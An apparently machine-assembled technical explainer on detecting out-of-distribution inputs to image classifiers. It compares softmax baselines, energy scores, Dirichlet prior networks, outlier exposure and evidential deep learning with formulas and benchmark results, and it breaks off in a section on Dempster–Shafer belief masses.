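# Logit magnitude and Dirichlet evidence models for detecting out-of-distribution inputs

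## Logits, softmax and the Dirichlet distribution

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs unlike the data a machine learning model was trained on. A neural network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of animal and vehicle will also assign a photograph of a house number to one of the ten, because it can only output those classes. An OOD detector flags such inputs so that a person or a fallback system can deal with them. Many detectors use the output of the classifier's last layer. For each of its K classes, the network computes a raw score, the logit z_k, and the softmax function turns the K logits into K probabilities that sum to one. Softmax preserves the differences between the logits but discards their overall size. A group of methods developed around 2018 uses that size to judge how closely an input resembles the training data, often through the Dirichlet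 distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities.

### The detection task and its metrics

A detector gives each input x a score s(x), which is higher for inputs that look more unfamiliar, and flags x when the score reaches a threshold. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, counts an image as OOD when its true label lies outside the K known classes, so a blurry photograph of a dog is still in-distribution for a classifier with a dog class. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, also counts a dog as OOD if its breed is missing from the training set.

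OOD inputs vary in how hard they are to detect, and are usually divided into "near" ones, which resemble the training data, and "far" ones, which do not. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues use two other collections of object photographs as near OOD, and sets of handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far OOD. They could not separate near from far by meaning for the thousand classes of ImageNet, so they sorted those test sets by how well existing detectors performed on them, which makes "near" on ImageNet partly a label for difficulty.

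The best score for detecting OOD inputs is the ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x), where p_ood is the density of OOD inputs and p_id is the density of in-distribution inputs. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma to show that this ratio catches the largest share of OOD inputs at every false-alarm rate. Nobody knows these densities for photographs, and p_ood depends on which OOD inputs happen to turn up. The ratio also does not depend on labels, which are what a classifier learns to predict. Any score computed from logits is therefore a substitute for the ratio, and only experiments can show how good a substitute it is.

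Most of those experiments report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). Lowering the score threshold catches more OOD inputs but also raises more false alarms, and the ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so replacing a score with its logarithm, or with any other increasing function of it, does not change the AUROC.

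When OOD inputs are rare, a detector can have an excellent AUROC even though most of the inputs it flags are not OOD. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are OOD, and a detector catches 95 of them but also flags 5% of the rest. It raises 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than two in every hundred flags are correct. *What Information Matters?* (2026) recommends the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) for such cases, where precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags.

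A detector that guesses at random gets an AUPR about equal to the share of positives in the test set, so AUPR should be judged against that share. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested a classifier of handwritten digits against a mixture of noise and images from other datasets. With the OOD inputs as the positive class, AUPR was 98%, compared with 80% for guessing. With the digits as the positive class, AUPR was only 76%, but this was a larger improvement over guessing, which would have scored 20%. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, reports AUPR with each class as the positive and combines the two values with a harmonic mean.

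The false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) is measured at a single threshold, and its definition depends on which class is treated as positive. Zhang and colleagues treat the OOD class as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. *OpenOOD* (2022), the earlier version of the same benchmark, treats the in-distribution class as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. On a ROC curve with OOD as the positive class, the first definition corresponds to the point where the true positive rate is 95%, and the second to the point where the false positive rate is 5%. Both conventions were still in use in May 2026. *What Information Matters?* uses the first, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026)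 uses the second. AUROC is the same under both conventions, but FPR95 figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same one.

### What softmax keeps and what it drops

Hendrycks and Gimpel also introduced the baseline that researchers still compare new detectors with. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Their score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest of the K probabilities, and a low value marks an input as suspect. They did not trust MSP as a direct measure of confidence. When they fed random noise to the digit classifier, the average MSP was 91%. Real digits mostly scored even higher, so MSP still ranked inputs fairly well, although its values were far too high for noise. Its AUROC was 90% on that noise and 85% on typeset letters.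 For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on photographs of scenes, it was 95%.

The other standard baseline is predictive entropy, −Σ p_k ln p_k, where p_k is the softmax probability of class k. It is zero when one class holds all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally likely. Entropy depends on all the probabilities, while MSP depends only on the largest. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) both have an MSP of 0.5, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04. In practice, the two baselines tend to give similar results. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that results from MSP closely matched those from the divergence of the softmax output from the uniform distribution, which equals ln K minus the entropy and so ranks inputs in the same way as entropy.

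Neither baseline cleanly separates in-distribution from OOD inputs, even on an easy test. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on MNIST digits and tested it on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, which he classes as far OOD. Entropy achieved an AUROC of 0.97, but some clothing images had very low entropy and some malformed digits had high entropy.

One possible reason lies in the softmax formula:

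softmax_k(z) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Adding the same constant c to every logit multiplies both the numerator exp(z_k) and the denominator of the softmax by e^c, so the probabilities don't change. For c = 5, the denominator becomes about 148 times larger, but MSP and entropy stay the same because they depend only on the softmax probabilities.

"Overall size" here means this common offset. Multiplying the logits is different because it changes the gaps between them. For example, doubling (2, 1, 1) to (4, 2, 2) raises the MSP from 0.58 to 0.79.

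The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class. Like the softmax, it does not change when the same constant is added to every logit, so it does not directly constrain the offset a classifier produces on a given input.

### A distribution over probabilities

A softmax output is a single point, one list of K probabilities. With three classes, all such lists together fill a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one class, and the centre for (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The Dirichlet distribution spreads probability over this triangle, or over its higher-dimensional counterpart, the simplex, when K is larger. It has K positive parameters, the concentration parameters alpha_1 to alpha_K, and its density at a list p is

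Dir(p; alpha) = (1/B(alpha)) × p_1^(alpha_1 − 1) × … × p_K^(alpha_K − 1)

where B(alpha) is the constant that makes the density integrate to one. The sum of the parameters, alpha_0, is the precision. The mean probability of class k is m_k = alpha_k/alpha_0, and its variance is m_k(1 − m_k)/(alpha_0 + 1). Ratios between the parameters thus fix where the distribution sits, while their sum fixes how tightly it clusters there.

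*A Survey on Dirichlet Neural Networks* uses a die of unknown bias to explain why the parameters behave like counts. If we start with a Dirichlet distribution over the face probabilities, Bayes' rule gives another Dirichlet distribution after each roll, with alpha_k increased by one when face k comes up. For a three-sided die, the parameters (1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100) both give each face a mean probability of one third, but the standard deviation is 0.24 for the first and 0.027 for the second. Someone who starts with the first distribution before any rolls reaches the second after seeing each face 99 times, and then has good grounds for calling the die fair.

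A Dirichlet density with parameters (100, 1, 1) has a sharp peak near one corner of the triangle, one with (100, 100, 100) has a sharp peak at the centre, and one with (1, 1, 1) is flat. Low precision does not always mean a flat density, however. With (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the exponents in the density are negative, and the mass concentrates along the edges and in the corners. A list of probabilities drawn from this distribution usually gives nearly all the probability to one class, but which class varies from draw to draw, and the mean for each class is still one third.

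Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, proposed that a network should use three of these shapes: a peak at a corner when it is confident, a peak at the centre when the input is noisy or the classes overlap, and a flat distribution when the input is out-of-distribution (OOD). Some later work aims for the edge-heavy shape on OOD inputs instead.

In *Prior and Posterior Networks*, Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021) compared a network with Dirichlet outputs to an ensemble of 50 ordinary networks on the Iris data, using petal measurements from three species of flower. For a test flower in the region where two species overlap, the Dirichlet network put all its density between the two corners of the simplex that represent those species. For a second flower, far from all three clusters, its density was almost uniform, while the ensemble's predictions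 were still skewed towards two of the species, though more scattered than for the first flower. The example illustrates the aim of the method, but it gives little evidence about photographs because the test points were hand-picked and each flower had only two measurements.

### From logits to concentration parameters

A classifier needs hardly any rebuilding to produce a Dirichlet distribution, since it already outputs one number per class. Those numbers only have to become positive. One way is to exponentiate them:

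alpha_k = exp(z_k)

When each alpha_k is the exponentiated logit of class k, the mean alpha_k/alpha_0 is the softmax probability of that class, as Malinin and Gales note. The precision alpha_0 is the sum of the exponentiated logits, which cancels out of softmax. Every softmax classifier can therefore be interpreted as a Dirichlet model whose precision has not been examined. Malinin and Gales call that precision "degenerate" under standard cross-entropy training, meaning that the loss does not determine it.

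The other mapping goes through evidence, a non-negative number e_k computed from logit k and read as support for class k:

alpha_k = e_k + 1

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, obtain e_k with an output function such as ReLU, which replaces negative logits with zero. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) uses softplus, ln(1 + exp(z_k)), a smooth version of ReLU, and exp(z_k) is a third option. Because 1 is added to each e_k, every parameter is at least 1. The distribution is therefore flat when there is no evidence for any class, and it cannot take the edge-heavy shape.

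Summed over the classes, those added 1s make a constant, K, which serves as the prior weight. Vacuity is the prior weight's share of the precision:

vacuity = K / (K + e_1 + … + e_K) = K / alpha_0

Vacuity equals 1 when there is no evidence and falls towards 0 as evidence accumulates for any class or classes. Sensoy and colleagues give a ten-class example with 40 units of evidence for one class and none for the other nine. The precision is 50, the vacuity is 10/50 = 0.2, and the mean probability of the favoured class is 41/50 = 0.82.

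With exponential evidence, e_k = exp(z_k), and a fixed number of classes, vacuity falls as the sum of exponentiated logits rises. The energy score, which is the negative logarithm of that sum, also falls. The two scores therefore rank inputs identically and have the same AUROC on the same network. If an evidential method beats an energy score, the gain must come from its network's training or from a different way of turning logits into evidence.

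### Four inputs

Take a classifier with three classes and exponential evidence, and four inputs with these logits:

| Logits | MSP | Entropy | Sum of exp(z_k) | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 1, 1) | 0.987 | 0.08 | 408.9 | 0.007 |
| (1, −4, −4) | 0.987 | 0.08 | 2.75 | 0.52 |
| (5, 5, 5) | 0.333 | 1.10 | 445.2 | 0.007 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.333 | 1.10 | 3 | 0.5 |

Every logit differs by 5 between the first two rows, and likewise between the last two, so softmax gives the same probabilities within each pair. A detector with an MSP threshold of 0.9 accepts both (6, 1, 1) and (1, −4, −4) and flags the other two.

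Vacuity, unlike softmax, distinguishes the logits (5, 5, 5) from (0, 0, 0) in the table. On the evidential reading, (5, 5, 5) means that the input is ambiguous but familiar, with strong evidence for each of the three classes, as might happen with a smudged digit of a kind common in the training data. The logits (0, 0, 0) mean that the input is unfamiliar, with little evidence for any class. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric. It comes from noise or class overlap, and more data would not remove it. They class the second kind as epistemic, which more data would remove, although Malinin and Gales use a separate term, distributional uncertainty, for uncertainty about out-of-distribution inputs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) illustrates the same table with four Dirichlet distributions, one for each combination of "dominant"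 or "balanced" with "certain" or "uncertain".

The most important case in practice is (1, −4, −4). Its softmax output looks confident, but more than half of its precision comes from the prior. The mapping alpha_k = e_k + 1 also lowers the mean for the top class from 0.987 to 0.65. For (6, 1, 1), it lowers that mean only from 0.987 to 0.982.

Vacuity hardly distinguishes the clear case (6, 1, 1) from the ambiguous case (5, 5, 5), so a system that should abstain on both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs needs a second measure. Vacuity also depends on the evidence function. Under ReLU, (0, 0, 0) yields no evidence and a vacuity of 1, while (1, −4, −4) yields one unit of evidence and a vacuity of 0.75. With exponential evidence, (1, −4, −4) has a slightly higher vacuity than (0, 0, 0). Changing the evidence function can therefore alter the ranking of inputs, and with it the AUROC.

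All four sets of logits are invented, and "familiar" and "unfamiliar" are only interpretations of them. A network could give (1, −4, −4) to every training image that now receives (6, 1, 1), and its cross-entropy loss on each would still be 0.013. Real networks do sometimes behave as the table suggests. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) shows a classifier that gave a CIFAR-10 image a top probability of 1.0 and a house number 0.99. The logarithms of the exponential sums were 11.19 and 7.11, so the first sum was about 59 times the second. This is only one pair, and researchers disagree about whether real networks produce such logits reliably, and why.

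Malinin and Gales argue that a Dirichlet distribution's precision means little unless the loss function sets it, so they train their prior networks on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Sensoy and colleagues train without unfamiliar examples and use subjective logic, a formal calculus of belief and doubt, to compare the total evidence with a fixed constant. Liu and colleagues argue that the sum of an ordinary classifier's exponentiated logits is already larger on familiar inputs and can be used directly. Posterior networks, which Ulmer and colleagues survey, base evidence on an estimate of how dense the training data are around an input. Critics deny that any of these kinds of evidence measures a model's ignorance. Paplhám and colleagues add that detecting out-of-distribution inputs and identifying where a model errs for lack of data are different tasks with different best scores.

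## The case for training precision on unfamiliar examples

Cross-entropy leaves the precision of a Dirichlet output undetermined, so Malinin and Gales conclude that getting a useful precision requires a different loss, one that explicitly trains for high precision on the training data and low precision on examples from elsewhere. They call a network trained this way a prior network because it outputs a prior distribution over lists of class probabilities.

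### Data, model and distributional uncertainty

Malinin and Gales divide the uncertainty in a prediction into three kinds, by source. Data uncertainty is their term for aleatoric uncertainty. Model uncertainty is uncertainty about the network's parameters, given a finite training set. Distributional uncertainty comes from a mismatch between the training data and the input. They call data uncertainty a "known-unknown", because a model can be sure that an input is ambiguous, and distributional uncertainty an "unknown-unknown". The right response depends on the source. For example, the remedy for high distributional uncertainty is to collect training data of the new kind.

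In their formula for a prediction, each source has its own factor:

P(y | x, D) = ∫∫ P(y | p) × P(p | x, θ) × P(θ | D) dp dθ

D is the training set, θ is the network's parameters, and p is a list of class probabilities. The factors describe data, distributional and model uncertainty, in that order. Bayesian methods without the middle factor can detect an unfamiliar input only when different settings of θ give different predictions. Monte Carlo dropout, a common approximation, runs one network many times with units switched off at random. Each run gives one point on the simplex, and the points are meant to cluster for familiar inputs and scatter for unfamiliar ones. Malinin and Gales object that it is hard to choose a prior over millions of parameters that produces this behaviour, and that repeated runs take a lot of computation. A prior network outputs the spread directly in a single pass.

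However, their experiments do not cover all three sources of uncertainty. They replace P(θ | D) with a single fitted set of parameters, assuming this is good enough with suitable regularisation and enough data. This leaves out model uncertainty, so the precision reflects only what the network has learned from its two sets of training examples.

### Targets for the logits

The loss has one term for in-distribution examples and one for OOD examples:

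L = E_in[KL(Dir(target) || Dir(alpha(x)))] + E_out[KL(Dir(flat) || Dir(alpha(x)))]

KL(P || Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(P/Q) over draws from P, and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. For two Dirichlet distributions with parameters beta and alpha, it has an exact formula, so training needs no sampling:

KL(Dir(beta) || Dir(alpha)) = ln Γ(beta_0) − ln Γ(alpha_0) + Σ [ln Γ(alpha_k) − ln Γ(beta_k)] + Σ (beta_k − alpha_k)(ψ(beta_k) − ψ(beta_0))

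Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers, and ψ, the digamma function, is the derivative of ln Γ.

The OOD target is the flat Dirichlet distribution, with every parameter equal to 1. For in-distribution examples, Malinin and Gales choose a target precision by hand and take the target means from the label. A label that gives the correct class all the probability would require parameters of zero for the other classes, making the target an infinitely sharp spike that is difficult to fit with this loss. They therefore smooth the label, giving each wrong class a small probability ε and the correct class 1 − (K − 1)ε.

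For example, with ten classes, a target precision of 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the correct class has a target mean of 0.91 and a parameter of 910, and each wrong class has a parameter of 10. Since alpha_k = exp(z_k), the correct logit should be ln 910 = 6.81 and the others ln 10 = 2.30. For an OOD input, every parameter should be 1, which gives a precision of 10 and makes every logit 0.

These targets differ in their softmax probabilities as well as their precision. Softmax turns the in-distribution logits into a top probability of 0.91 and the OOD logits into 0.10 for every class. If a network met both targets, MSP alone would therefore be enough to separate the two kinds of input.

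### Scores from a Dirichlet output

MSP and entropy can be computed from the mean of the Dirichlet distribution, as for any classifier. Two further scores depend on its spread. Mutual information is the entropy of the mean, which measures total uncertainty, minus the average entropy of the lists drawn from the distribution, which measures data uncertainty:

MI = −Σ (alpha_k/alpha_0) × [ln(alpha_k/alpha_0) − ψ(alpha_k + 1) + ψ(alpha_0 + 1)]

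It is large when each draw makes a fairly definite prediction but the draws disagree. Differential entropy measures how widely the density spreads over the simplex:

h = Σ ln Γ(alpha_k) − ln Γ(alpha_0) − Σ (alpha_k − 1)(ψ(alpha_k) − ψ(alpha_0))

Differential entropy is highest for the flat distribution, and it can be negative because it is computed from a density. In the ten-class example, it is −39.4 for the in-distribution target and −12.8 for the OOD target. Mutual information is 0.004 for the in-distribution target and 0.37 for the OOD target.

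In theory, both scores should help with ambiguous inputs, because they are lower for a sharp peak at the centre of the simplex than for a flat distribution, while MSP and entropy are the same for the two distributions.

### What the 2018 experiments found

Malinin and Gales trained a prior network on CIFAR-10, with the object photographs of CIFAR-100 as its OOD training data. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, none of them shared with CIFAR-10. They tested it on house numbers (SVHN), scenes (LSUN) and TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. These are the AUROCs, in per cent:

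| Network and score | SVHN | LSUN | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, MSP | 90.1 | 89.8 | 87.5 |
| Plain network, entropy | 90.8 | 91.4 | 88.7 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 83.7 | 89.3 | 86.9 |
| Prior network, MSP | 98.1 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
| Prior network, mutual information | 98.2 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
| Prior network, differential entropy | 98.5 | 94.6 | 94.6 |

Almost all of the improvement came from the training. With MSP as the score, replacing the plain network with the prior network added 8.0, 4.6 and 6.8 points. Switching the prior network's score from MSP to differential entropy added only another 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. The classification error rose from 8.0% to 8.5%.

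The plain network had seen no OOD images, so the table does not show whether the Dirichlet loss or the extra images produced the gain. The extra images, from CIFAR-100, were also fairly similar to one of the test sets, TinyImageNet, since both consist of object photographs. For a network trained on SVHN, the OOD training data was CIFAR-10. For MNIST digits, Malinin and Gales generated the OOD data with factor analysis, a simple statistical model of the images, and increased the variance of its hidden variables to push the samples towards the edge of the training data.

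Malinin and Gales suspected that the Dirichlet scores added so little because the classes in CIFAR-10 and MNIST are easy to tell apart. To test this, they measured how well each score separated MNIST digits from Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, after adding Gaussian noise to the inputs in both training and testing. The noise had a standard deviation of 3, on pixel values between −1 and 1. With it, the AUROC of the plain network's entropy fell from 98.8 to 58.4, but that of the prior network's differential entropy held at 99.8.

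The choice of score clearly mattered here. On the same noisy inputs, the prior network's mutual information had an AUROC of only 22.3, where guessing would have scored 50, so it usually ranked a noisy digit as less familiar than an Omniglot character. In theory it should have done the opposite, because noise in familiar digits is data uncertainty, which mutual information subtracts.

### When classes overlap

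A flaw in the loss may explain that result. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) shows that the original Prior Network loss lowers precision on familiar inputs whose classes overlap.

Suppose a certain kind of input belongs to each of two classes half the time. With the target values from the 2019 paper, half of these examples have the target (101, 1) and the other half (1, 101). Averaged over the examples, the loss compares the network's single Dirichlet distribution with an equal mixture of the two targets, which has a peak at each end. The original loss, now called forward KL, has the target as its first argument, so it becomes very large if the network assigns almost no density to a region where the target density is high. The best-fitting Dirichlet distribution must therefore cover both ends. Its parameters are about (0.21, 0.21), for a precision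 of 0.42. The OOD target for two classes is (1, 1), with a precision of 2, so a familiar but ambiguous input would have lower precision than an unfamiliar one.

Malinin and Gales swap the arguments and minimise the reverse KL, KL(Dir(alpha(x)) || Dir(target)). Averaging this loss over conflicting labels is equivalent, up to a constant, to using a single Dirichlet target whose parameters are the averages of the individual targets' parameters. In the example, that target is (51, 51), which has a precision of 102 and a sharp peak at the midpoint, as the theory of prior networks requires for an ambiguous input. Forward KL would be a sensible loss if the correct Dirichlet distribution were known for every input, but ordinary datasets supply only one label per input.

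Malinin and Gales compared the forward and reverse KL losses on an artificial dataset of three overlapping clusters, with OOD training points in a thin shell around them. Under forward KL, mutual information was higher along class boundaries than outside the data. Under reverse KL, it was low inside the data and high outside.

Reverse KL also removed the need for the extra cross-entropy term used in the 2018 network for CIFAR-10. Without that term, forward KL gave an error of 14.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.0% for a plain network and 7.5% for reverse KL. According to an approximation in the paper, reverse KL is a scaled cross-entropy loss plus a term that pulls the precision towards a fixed value, so it already trains the classifier.

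Reverse KL improved detection more on some datasets than on others. For CIFAR-10 networks scored by mutual information, it raised the AUROC from 91.6 to 95.7 on LSUN and from 92.4 to 95.7 on TinyImageNet. On SVHN, the change from 97.8 to 98.2 was well within the variation between training runs. An ensemble of five plain networks scored 93.2 on LSUN, 90.3 on TinyImageNet and 89.5 on SVHN.

### The same extra images without a Dirichlet

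Neither comparison with plain networks is quite fair, because only the prior networks had OOD examples to learn from. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, gave such examples to an ordinary softmax classifier. Their method, outlier exposure, adds one term to cross-entropy:

L = E_in[−ln p_y(x)] + λ × E_out[−(1/K) Σ ln p_k(x)]

The term that outlier exposure adds to the loss is smallest when the softmax output on an outlier is uniform, which happens whenever all the logits are equal. With ten classes, the term has the same value whether all ten logits are 0, 5 or −5. Like a prior network's loss, outlier exposure trains the differences between the logits, but it does not constrain their common offset.

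Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned trained classifiers for ten epochs, mostly with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, or from a large version of ImageNet. Averaged over many test sets, the AUROC of MSP rose from 89.3 to 97.8 for CIFAR-10, from 73.1 to 87.9 for CIFAR-100 and from 64.9 to 92.2 for TinyImageNet. The method also worked on text, raising AUROC from 82.7 to 97.7 for a classifier of newsgroup posts.

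These results weaken the 2018 case for prior networks considerably. If training on outliers improves a softmax network this much, a prior network's lead over a softmax network trained without them is poor evidence that precision matters. A proper test has to train both methods on the same outliers.

### Pushing precision below the flat distribution

In *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*, Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020) propose a new loss and argue that reverse KL still leaves ambiguous inputs looking too much like OOD ones. The Dirichlet distributions (0.01, 0.01, 101.98) and (34, 34, 34) have the same precision, 102, but the second has about twelve times the mutual information. In their tests, reverse-KL networks also gave lower precision to the in-distribution images they misclassified.

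The proposed solution is to move the OOD target further away, replacing the flat Dirichlet distribution with an edge-heavy one whose parameters are all well below 1. Setting a low target of 0.1 for every class in the reverse KL loss did not achieve this. Some parameters came out below 1 and others above it, and for a CIFAR-100 network tested on TinyImageNet, the AUROC of mutual information fell from 83.8 to 80.4.

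They therefore returned to cross-entropy and added a separate term for the size of the logits:

L_in = E_in[−ln p_y(x) − (λ_in/K) Σ sigmoid(z_k)]

L_out = E_out[−(1/K) Σ ln p_k(x) − (λ_out/K) Σ sigmoid(z_k)]

The total loss is L_in + γL_out, where γ weights the loss on OOD examples. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), rises from 0 to 1 as z increases, so a positive λ_in rewards large logits on in-distribution examples and a negative λ_out penalises them on OOD examples. If λ_in and λ_out are both zero, the loss is the same as that of outlier exposure.

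The precision is a sum of exponentials and has no upper limit, so rewarding it directly would swamp the cross-entropy term and damage classification. In practice, it also made the training loss numerically undefined. The sigmoid levels off, so pushing logits much beyond about 5 or −5 gains little. Ten logits of −5 give a precision of 0.07, compared with 10 for the flat target, although the softmax output is uniform in both cases.

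Nandy and colleagues compared the methods on a CIFAR-100 classifier, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD training set for every method that used one. The AUROCs, averaged over three runs, were:

| Training and score | TinyImageNet | LSUN | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only, entropy | 71.4 | 75.0 | 64.7 |
| Outlier exposure, entropy | 91.2 | 93.7 | 81.2 |
| Reverse KL, mutual information | 83.8 | 89.3 | 76.9 |
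| New loss, entropy | 90.7 | 94.0 | 79.5 |
| New loss, mutual information | 94.5 | 96.5 | 85.2 |

Reverse KL did worse than outlier exposure on all three test sets, so a Dirichlet loss does not automatically make better use of the same outliers. Entropy, which ignores the common offset, performed about as well with the new loss as it did after outlier exposure. Mutual information was 2.5 to 5.7 points better with the same networks, outliers and test images. This is the strongest evidence for training the size of the logits, because only the score differs.

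The edge-heavy shape contributed little. With λ_in = 0.5 and λ_out = 0, a setting that rewards large logits on training data but neither rewards nor penalises them on outliers, mutual information still reached 93.6 on TinyImageNet and 95.9 on LSUN. Penalising large logits on outliers as well added only 0.9 and 0.6 points. The penalty alone reached 91.1 and 93.8. Most of the benefit over outlier exposure thus came from raising the logits of familiar images.

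For a CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 as the outliers, the new loss had less room to improve on outlier exposure. On TinyImageNet, entropy scored 98.3 after outlier exposure, and both entropy and mutual information scored 99.0 with the new loss. A two-class network that had only learned to tell CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images also scored 99.0. When the datasets swapped roles, however, the two-class network scored 84.8 on TinyImageNet, against 94.5 for mutual information with the new loss. Nandy and colleagues had expected this. If TinyImageNet looks more like CIFAR-100 than like CIFAR-10, a network that has only learned to separate those two will flag TinyImageNet images when CIFAR-100 supplies the outliers, but accept them when CIFAR-10 does.

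The new loss also changes which score works. An edge-heavy distribution is sharply concentrated, so its differential entropy is very low, as it is for a confident prediction. For the CIFAR-10 classifier tested on TinyImageNet, differential entropy had an AUROC of 6.0, so it ranked almost every pair of in-distribution and out-of-distribution images the wrong way round. Differential entropy, Malinin and Gales's best score in 2018, is therefore unusable in its original direction on these networks.

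### Outliers that nobody has collected

All these methods need examples of unfamiliar inputs before the real ones arrive. Malinin and Gales acknowledge that the true OOD distribution is unknown, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* notes that someone has to scrape, curate or download a substitute. Sensoy and colleagues avoid the problem by training on in-distribution data alone. The argument for using outliers is that a network can learn something general from them, but this has to be tested by experiment.

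Hendrycks and colleagues provide the best evidence that training on one kind of outlier can improve detection of other kinds. They removed from their outliers every image that also appeared in the CIFAR datasets and did not tune the method to particular test sets. Training a house-number classifier with natural photographs as outliers raised its AUROC for detecting emojis from 96.4 to 99.8.

The choice of outliers still made a large difference. Adding noise to copies of the training images did not help on complex datasets, because the classifier soon learned to recognise the noise. Images from a generative network trained to produce examples near the classifier's decision boundary raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 only from 88.1 to 89.6, while varied real images raised it to 97.2. Variety mattered more than quantity. A CIFAR-10 classifier's average AUPR rose from 78.5% with ten CIFAR-100 classes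 as outliers to 85.1% with thirty, and further classes added almost nothing. A sample of 50,000 web images worked nearly as well as the much larger collection.

A network can learn to rely on superficial cues if the outliers it trains on are too easy to recognise. In the text experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues improved detection significantly by processing the outliers to look more like the training data. But concentrating on the hardest outliers made detection of plain noise slightly worse.

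The evidence conflicts on whether CIFAR-10 outliers help a CIFAR-100 classifier. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the outliers hardly helped, but Nandy and colleagues' table shows outlier exposure with the same pairing raising the AUROC on TinyImageNet by about 20 points. The two teams used different networks and partly different test sets, and neither paper resolves the discrepancy.

In the reverse-KL experiments, results with the same training outliers varied widely across test sets. A CIFAR-100 prior network trained with TinyImageNet as the OOD data scored 100.0 on LSUN but 57.8 on CIFAR-10, where an ensemble of five plain networks scored 76.5. Malinin and Gales blame the low score on both the classifier, which had an error rate of 28.1%, and the outliers, which they think did not provide enough contrast.

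Later research has tried to make training on outliers more effective. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes several variants of outlier exposure. MixOE blends outliers with training images, DOE transforms them into harder examples, and DAL searches for the worst case within a set distance of the outlier distribution. OCL assigns outliers to a separate class. Hendrycks and colleagues had also tried a separate class and found it less effective than a uniform output over the ordinary classes.

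Wan and colleagues question the uniform target. A school bus is more like a truck than a cat, and training the network to give truck and cat the same probability erases that information. Their method divides the logits of an outlier by a temperature T, which the network learns during training, and uses the softmax of the result as the target. A higher temperature makes this target flatter, and an infinite one would make it uniform, as in ordinary outlier exposure. The theoretical argument relies partly on an upper limit for the gap between average in-distribution and OOD confidence, which does not establish how large the gap will be, so the experiments are stronger evidence for the method.

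For CIFAR-10, the method lowered FPR95 relative to outlier exposure by 2.40% on near OOD inputs and 2.51% on far ones. For CIFAR-100, the reductions were 0.64% and 9.11%. Both methods use softmax outputs as targets, so neither determines the common offset of the logits.

A medical application also had trouble with near inputs. In *Distributional Shifts in Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2021) trained a prior network to flag images unsuitable for an automatic eye-disease classifier. The in-distribution data came from Singapore's national screening programme, and the outliers were 25,000 natural photographs and 1,200 retina images from one other source. Retina images from elsewhere would count as in-distribution under the benchmark definition of OOD by label, because the classes are the same. They are still a risk for a clinic if the classifier performs worse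 on them.

At a threshold that flagged 5% of the programme's own test images, the detector caught between 97.7% and 100% of photographs that did not show a retina. A plain classifier's entropy caught less than 2% of them. The detector also flagged 90.9% of new retina images from the source that had supplied the 1,200 outliers. For two sources absent from its training, it flagged only 17.1% and 21.4% of images, compared with 2.3% and 6.1% for entropy. Allowing 10% false alarms raised the detector's rates only to 30.8% and 34.7%. The disease classifier had an AUROC of 91.0 and 87.7 on those two sources, compared with 92.9 on the programme's own images.

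## The case for weighing evidence against a constant

Sensoy and colleagues' evidential deep learning method trains a network only on ordinary labelled data, without outliers. It identifies unfamiliar inputs by comparing the network's total evidence with a constant, the prior weight.

### Belief masses and the mass left over

The comparison comes from the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, which generalises Bayesian probability to subjective beliefs. Ordinary probability divides all its mass among the possible answers, but Dempster–Shafer theory also allows mass on sets of answers, including the set of all of them. Mass on the full set favours no answer, so it means "I do not know". Suppose a patient has one of three diseases. A doctor who knows they are equally common can put a third of the mass on each, while a doctor who knows nothing about them can put all of it on the full set. If each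 had to give a single list of probabilities, both would probably give (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

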